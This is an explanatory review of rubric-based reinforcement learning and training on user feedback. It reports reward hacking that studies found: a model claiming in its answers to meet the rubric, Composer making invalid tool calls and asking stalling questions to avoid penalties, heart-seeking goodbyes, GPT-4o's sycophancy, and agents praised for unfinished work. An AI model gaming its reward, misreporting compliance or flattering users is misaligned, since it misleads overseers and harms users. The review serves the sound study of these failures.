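They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models, so experts contribute to this study mainly through its tests. During training, a single language model graded the answers against the rubrics, GPT-4o-mini in the weak-grader runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the strong-grader runs. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the current model's answers to 300 test questions, but these grades were never part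 of the reward.

At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
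| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model (21.4% untrained) | 29.3% at its peak, 27.7% at the end | 31.9% at its peak, 31.6% at the end |

The rejected share could have risen partly because real improvements became rarer, so the grader's ordinary mistakes made up more of the new credits. But the other measures also show a decline. With the weak grader, the panel's score for the medical model peaked around step 250 and then slipped, and the model's HealthBench score fell after step 200, while the training reward kept rising. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak grader produced a similar pattern.

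In training, the weak grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, a difference that an ordinary agreement study would hardly have predicted. On answers that medical experts had marked criterion by criterion, the weak grader reached a macro F1 of 76.3 and the strong one 80.2. A company might accept a four-point gap to save money, especially if it only wanted to monitor its assistant. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the same labels, about the same as the strong grader, so some of their disagreements with it may be their own mistakes.

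Both graders failed in similar ways. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly marked a criterion as met, the answer met only part of it. For example, a billing reply might explain the annual fee but omit the credit that the same criterion requires. In another 35%, the grader accepted something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Criteria that each cover a single point, like those in PRBench, should reduce the first kind of error.

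Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the effect of grader error by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics improved from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Since only the bonus differed, this is direct evidence that a grader's bias can turn a gain into a loss, although real biases may be weaker than the bonus the researchers chose.

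### What the rubric leaves out

Even training with the strong grader did not make the medical model's answers better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained and untrained models' answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. It rated the trained model higher for completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91).

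About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a list of symptoms. Less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became almost three times as long and contained more false statements. Listing every false or irrelevant thing that a reply about two charges might add is much harder than listing what a good reply should mention.

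The instructions given to the judges without a rubric probably widened the gap. These judges had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions. In the 718 HealthBench comparisons where neither way of judging gave a tie, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. The trained model's answers to those questions had lengthened less, which may partly explain the weaker reversal.

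A stronger grader reduced the loss of overall quality by about half in medicine and about four-fifths in science, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model in both subjects.

### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the way scores on separate criteria are added together. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

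Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. The HealthBench gains reported by Lyu et al. and Gunjal et al. are coverage scores, so they do not rule out a similar loss of appropriateness. However, Lyu et al.'s model also did better on a separate test of safety and ethics.

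A rubric for the two-charges trace can show how this happens. One reply is short and correct. The other is long and helpful in many small ways, but calls the annual fee a duplicate charge and promises a refund.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct reply | Long, wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the second charge is the annual fee | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| States the amount of the March credit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
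| Gives the date of the plan change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the next billing date | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says where to download invoices | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Says how to reach support | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Offers further help | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **5/9 = 0.56** | **6/9 = 0.67** |

The wrong reply gets the highest score even though the first criterion has three times the weight of any other. Training would move the assistant toward such replies, because adding a line about invoices is easier than reading the account correctly.

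Now suppose the first three criteria form one group, "explains the charge", and the other four form another, "says what to do next". A group earns its full weight only if the reply meets every criterion in it:

reward = (sum of the weights of the fully met groups) / (sum of all weights)

The short reply completes the first group and still scores 5/9. The long reply completes only the second group, so its score drops to 4/9 = 0.44. Its mentions of the credit and the date add no points.

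Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose the assistant meets the first criterion 10% of the time and each of the next two 90% of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, raising the first criterion's rate by 10 points adds 0.033 to the average reward, and raising the third criterion's rate by the same amount adds 0.011. With groups, the first improvement adds 0.1 × 5/9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the second adds only 0.1 × 5/9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.005. Improving on the critical criterion therefore adds nine times as much reward as improving on the easy one, up from three times under the weighted sum.

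Meeting easy criteria can still make up for failing critical ones in a different group. If the company added two more simple courtesies to the second group, the long reply would score 6/11 and the short one 5/11, and the wrong reply would win again.

### ProRubric and the other changes to the reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that has a language model sort each question's criteria into two to five such groups before training. It rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes an answer fail the group whatever else it contains. In the billing rubric, a reply could fail the second group if it promises money that the company does not owe, and the long reply would then score zero. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group.

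The researchers compared ProRubric with many other changes. In the table, each trained result is an average over three training runs.

| Training of the medical model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight on critical criteria and less on trivial ones | 25.3 | 32.0 |
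| Groups, with the original wording of the criteria | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a moderate penalty for drifting | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| ProRubric, with the same penalty | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, but the resulting score of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's. The same pattern held for a larger model, which scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. The trained models still gained by adding material. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

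The comparison supports the view that adding up separate criteria causes much of the harm, but it does not show that groups are the best remedy. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10 is simpler and worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. ProRubric was clearly better only in science. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, so giving an important rule more points may not protect it.

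The researchers also conclude that length is not the cause, because shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. The shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's average, so the test can't show what would happen at the original length. But ProRubric's answers were even longer and scored almost ten points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

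Training the same model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, gave the best results in medicine. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. This method optimizes against the rubrics much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do. It lowered performance elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the larger model on a test of graduate-level science questions.

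Models did all the grading in this study. On an existing set of labels, the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but no clinician graded the trained models' answers. The fall was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, about 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with a model related to the training grader. All three judges found a decline, so its direction is more certain than its size.

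### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion would not always raise the policy's score. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, which kept their scores comparable. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions.

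Without dropout (the removal of about half the criteria), an 8-billion-parameter medical model reached its best score from the stronger judge, 31.2%, around step 240. That score then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for this model and a science model of the same size, with and without dropout.

| | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
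|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't raise the peak much. A team that can have a stronger judge grade a test set occasionally would do better to stop training near the peak, especially in science, where even the model with dropout had fallen about 16 points from its peak by step 600.

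The evidence on dropout is also thin, because nearly every result comes from a single training run. The largest medical gain, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. When Yang and colleagues repeated the dropout run, the model scored 23.1%, so the gain disappeared. The science results are more consistent, with gains at all three model sizes.

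It also matters which criteria are dropped, because if two are nearly the same, dropping one leaves the other to reward the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the largest of these gains depends on that same low repeat run. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers.

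### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Some reward hacking is easy to see in a model's answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *OPD Before RL* that a science model had learned to end its answers by stating that they met the rubric's criteria. In one such case, the model wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and the training judge gave the answer a perfect score.

That model had first learned to imitate a larger model's finished answers and then trained on rubric rewards. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to credit such claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

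The study's remedy keeps the reward the same and changes the preparation. The small model writes its own answers while a larger model, which can see the rubric, shows which words it would have favored at each point. After this preparation and the same kind of rubric training, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Imitation doesn't always do much worse than this method. In the study's final comparison of 7-billion-parameter models on science questions, a different judge with similar instructions gave the two methods similar scores, 0.815 and 0.829. Whichever preparation a company uses, it can also tell the training judge to ignore claims of compliance, with almost no extra work.

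### Where no collapse occurred

Hard optimization against a rubric does not always make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also scored answers in four domains on general criteria, such as putting the main request first and avoiding repetition. With the weighted sum, these scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges comparing answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing and tended to prefer its dialogue.

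In science the two judges disagreed. Among the pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 90.3% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those qualities differently. Whether the science model collapsed therefore depends on how much its users value completeness over focus.

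The researchers do not know why writing improved. One clue is that naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but by no detectable amount in writing. Adding unrequested material with real content still raised the writing reward substantially, however. Wang, Hao and colleagues also found no hacking in two of their eight combinations of task and added bias, perhaps because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature, so training had little chance to reinforce it.

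A company can look for such easy gains before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's medical answers and measured how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. The billing company could take some good replies and delete the sentence that explains the second charge. If the reward hardly changes, the company should fix the rubric or the judge before training.

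### Criteria kept out of training

The physicians' criteria revealed the fall in appropriateness because the model had never trained on them. The billing specialists could also keep a few criteria out of training, such as "the reply answers the customer's question in the first two sentences" and "the reply makes no promise that the company can't keep". These should be written to catch harmful replies as well as incomplete ones, since criteria that only check for required content would probably miss the same faults as the training rubric.

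The company would need to check early. When the researchers retrained their medical models and tested them every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check that works in some cases. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the team measures how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But with the strong grader, it kept improving even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, so it can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

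The company can add a useful held-out criterion to the reward, but it then needs a different one for the check. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one general criterion about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers did not count this as part of their method because the new criterion measured nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. They also found that answers could easily satisfy it for the wrong reasons. The training judge failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and 82% after the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only 57% after they deleted the answer's key sentence. A model trained on it could learn to leave out extra material without learning to include the advice that matters.

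## Deployed products that trained on feedback from use

Specialists can read only a small part of an application's output, while its users react to it all day. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have trained deployed models on user signals such as a heart emoji, a thumbs-down or an accepted edit. In live tests at Meta and Cursor, users then did more of what each company wanted. However, some of Meta's gain came from the model becoming more pleasing without becoming more useful, and OpenAI withdrew an update partly because of the same problem.

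### The case for user signals

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for Meta's approach, in which a company learns directly from its users. Annotators in RLHF follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so their preferences partly reflect what the researchers think users want. Users have their own goals, circumstances and values, and a model can improve by the annotators' standard without improving for users. Han and colleagues claim only that a user's reaction is a practical proxy for satisfaction.

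The argument also applies to expert labels, because specialists and the people they serve often want different things, as the dietitians' criteria showed. A customer's reply of "so do I owe this or not?" contains information that the specialist's verdict lacks.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. Han and colleagues chose this signal after comparing it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. New users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations. People who already like a chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

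About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers trained a classifier on one million replies, including 100,000 with hearts, which at that rate came from roughly 100 million messages. The classifier takes a reply and up to ten turns of conversation as input and estimates the probability that the reply receives a heart.

Like the billing company's pass/fail verdicts, the hearts are given to single replies in different conversations, so a classifier may learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies deserve them. Han and colleagues tested training on single answers by keeping one randomly chosen answer from each pair in a public preference dataset. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at ranking than one trained on the pairs, and the gap almost closed above 100,000 examples. But this test was easier than learning from hearts, which cluster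 in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In the test, the topic could not predict the label, because each question was equally likely to contribute its better or its worse answer.

The classifier still forecast changes in hearts well. The researchers had ten versions of the chatbot's model answer the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average predicted score and the change in hearts when it went live. However, none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the result supports using the classifier to compare ordinary updates but provides little evidence of its accuracy once a model trains against it.

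They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight on hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, compared with no weight | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
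| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is an increase from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%, and the interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. With that correction, the interval for the smaller gain might include zero.

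Han and colleagues give the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%. The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so the percentages mean little, but helpfulness clearly fell. They also write that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but in their table the version that gained 28% lost the most helpfulness and had more safety violations than the version without the heart reward.

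The trained models sounded more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The classifier was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the researchers concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone.

Training on hearts also rewarded goodbyes, because people often send a heart to close a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The models learned to sign off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user said hello and the model answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish and the most heavily trained version said goodbye turn after turn. A billing assistant trained this way might say goodbye before finding out which charge the customer meant.

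### Annotators as the main reward

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta report, describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. User signals played a smaller part here, and trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. The team also built models to predict user signals, including a thumbs-up and whether the user writes again within ten minutes. In a small study, the models for these two signals largely agreed with the annotator-based reward model about which version was better.

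However, Nie and colleagues found these predictors unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. Many thumbs-ups came at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The ratio of praise to complaint also varied by type of conversation, and the predictors gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. The team therefore used the predictors only to help choose replies for the model to imitate.

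Annotator preferences did not prevent overoptimization either. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations rated the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 43.7% for one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats such a gap as a warning and tries to keep the preference rate below 65%.

In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use, by up to 19.4% per active user. The team's stated goal was to increase use, but more use is weak evidence that the conversations were better for people.

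### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's best-known failure with user signals. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

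The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several of them together may have contributed by weakening the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage that reward caused.

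OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. Managers weighed a vague objection from a few people against the favorable results and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

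The testers noticed a problem that was not visible in users' approval, which supports keeping expert judgement in the process. It is weaker evidence for always following that judgement, because OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics are good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

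### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Programmers' actions can say more about an output than a heart does. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next change while someone is typing, and the programmer accepts it with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the model on these choices. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

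0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Otherwise, a model could raise its acceptance rate by offering only trivial changes.

Training needs on-policy data, so Cursor keeps releasing the current model to users and collecting their reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate.

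By these figures, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 of the old model's suggestions, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new model makes in the same situations, and reject 49 instead of 70. Tab improved mainly by interrupting people less often with suggestions they didn't want.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

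Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, and that training on real use avoids the errors of a simulated user. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

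In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The delay before responses also fell by 10.3%, which may have made some users more patient.

The training also produced two reward hacks. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

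Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never began to favor editing again, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate was stable. Meta's predictors were instead biased against clarifying questions, so the effect depends on how a company turns reactions into a reward.

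### Do real users expose reward hacks?

According to Jackson and colleagues, a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users trying to get work done are less forgiving. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack works like a bug report.

The argument depends on the reward being right, which is usually what is in doubt. In both of Composer's hacks, the reward left something out. Cursor's staff found the fall in editing by watching a separate statistic, and the post does not mention user complaints about either hack.

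The GPT-4o update is a harder case for the argument because users in the trial liked the behavior that OpenAI later judged harmful. Neither the reward nor the trial revealed the problem before OpenAI released the update to the public, in a product with 500 million weekly users. User feedback then helped expose it, as one of the signals OpenAI examined over the weekend after the release.

Programmers are likely to undo an edit that breaks their program, but someone who enjoys a flattering answer has no reason to press thumbs-down. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing where a bad output soon causes trouble for the person giving the feedback. Even in programming, the trouble can come too late to affect the feedback, because Composer receives most of it within an hour and a security flaw could go unnoticed in a project for months.

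Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer and users judge complete results. However, a single reward for a long task gives little indication of which step was wrong. Cursor added targeted feedback in words when training the later Composer 2.5, because one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### What company reports can establish

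None of these companies released the reactions it trained on, but their reports are still good evidence that the specific events they describe happened. A company has little reason to claim falsely that its model said goodbye to people typing gibberish, or that the company overruled its own testers.

The reported gains are harder to assess. Randomized live tests are a sound method, and Han and colleagues give enough numbers for readers to check their intervals, though they removed the values from their chart of the 0.95 correlation. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for either product. It also does not specify whether 2.28% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, the new figure would be 81.8% with a relative change and 82.3% with a percentage-point change.

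Most of the gains are also in the behavior that the training rewarded, or something close to it. Meta's model received more hearts after being trained to earn them, and Cursor's suggestions were accepted more often after training that rewarded acceptance. These results show that the training increased what it rewarded. Showing that the answers improved would require a separate measure, such as specialists' grades of replies from models with and without this training. Readers also can't tell how many similar projects failed and went unreported.

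### Feedback in public conversation logs

Researchers can check claims about user feedback more fully in public logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as corrections or rephrased requests. They used conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models.

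For each training set, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 questions, and two models with 7 billion parameters were trained to imitate those answers. Some sets used random questions, and others used questions whose original answers had received a complaint. In one version, the prompt to GPT-4o-mini also included the complaint. The table shows the results for WildChat on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.

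| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Questions that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of the three training sets on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Complaints from the LMSYS logs again hurt both models on WildBench and helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which is a disadvantage when the instructions are already precise. Training with KTO on the praise and complaints raised Mistral's scores but left Vicuna's MT-Bench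 score almost unchanged and lowered its WildBench score.

One difficulty is finding the feedback. The researchers labeled every turn in 108 conversations by hand and found that their automatic detector had caught only 36% of the feedback, and that 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. Praise can also be misleading. Some users praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused, so rewarding praised answers would reward the model for complying with such requests.

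Estimates of how common feedback is depend heavily on how feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback, and found it in more than half of the later user turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 238,636 turns from WildChat and counted follow-up questions as neutral. The model labeled 14.15% of turns as criticism, 1.26% as praise and 84.59% as neutral.

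Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its value. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, while a smaller model fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a judge comparing the two preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge often chose a stylistic improvement over the correction.

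This is a good reason to distrust a judge's preference on such revisions, but it does not overturn the WildBench result. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model on the feedback, and WildBench tests new questions, not the ones users complained about. The researchers also counted a problem as fixed when another judge decided that the revision had addressed the feedback, which favors a model that has read the feedback. That judge agreed well with people on errors the researchers had planted (kappa 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24).

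They also found that only about half of the real feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then a vegan one has not shown that the first recipe was bad.

### User signals and expert labels compared

| | User signals | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the traffic, but only a small share of replies gets a clear reaction | A few hundred traces, each with a verdict |
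| Delay | Seconds to hours for a reaction, longer for consequences | Until specialists next review traces |
| Selection | Users decide when to react | The team decides which traces to review |
| Content | Often only approval or disapproval | A verdict, a reason and perhaps a correction |
| What they miss | Errors that users can't see or that please them | Confusion among customers, and problems outside the sample |

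Only a large product gets many user signals. Suppose the billing company tests two versions of its assistant on 20,000 replies each, and customers send hearts at Meta's rate. Each version would receive about 20 hearts, and the counts would have to differ by more than roughly 12, or 60%, before the company could rule out chance. The company would learn far more from having two specialists grade 200 traces.

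They would also give more information per label. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers, the smaller model fixed 49% of them without help, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. These three kinds of feedback resemble a thumbs-down, a specialist's reason and a corrected answer. A model with access to the exact error wrote the feedback, so real comments would probably help less.

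Customers also have an interest in the outcome. Someone who asks for a refund on day 31 will usually prefer the answer that grants it. An assistant trained on customers' reactions would tend to approve such requests regardless of the refund policy.

The most serious gap is in what customers can see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small models that learned each night from the day's conversations. In one experiment, the models were agents serving customers who could not see the company's database. A separate model accepted a conversation for training if the customer's closing remarks seemed satisfied. It generally judged satisfaction correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures, because customers had sincerely thanked the agent for work it had not done. Over 30 days, the larger agents' success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

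Agents that learned only from real successes also declined, to 13%, so learning from bad examples may explain only part of the fall. The experiment had only three runs of each kind, and all the customers were simulated. In Kongsilp's online shopping experiment, customers did know the outcome, but their politeness caused similar damage. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because the model had learned from a few failed attempts (between one and three) in which customers thanked it before giving up.

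The customer with two charges, who was promised a refund within ten days, would probably thank the billing assistant as well. Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or canceling a booking. Here the company would have to wait the ten days to see whether the customer wrote again to ask where the money was.
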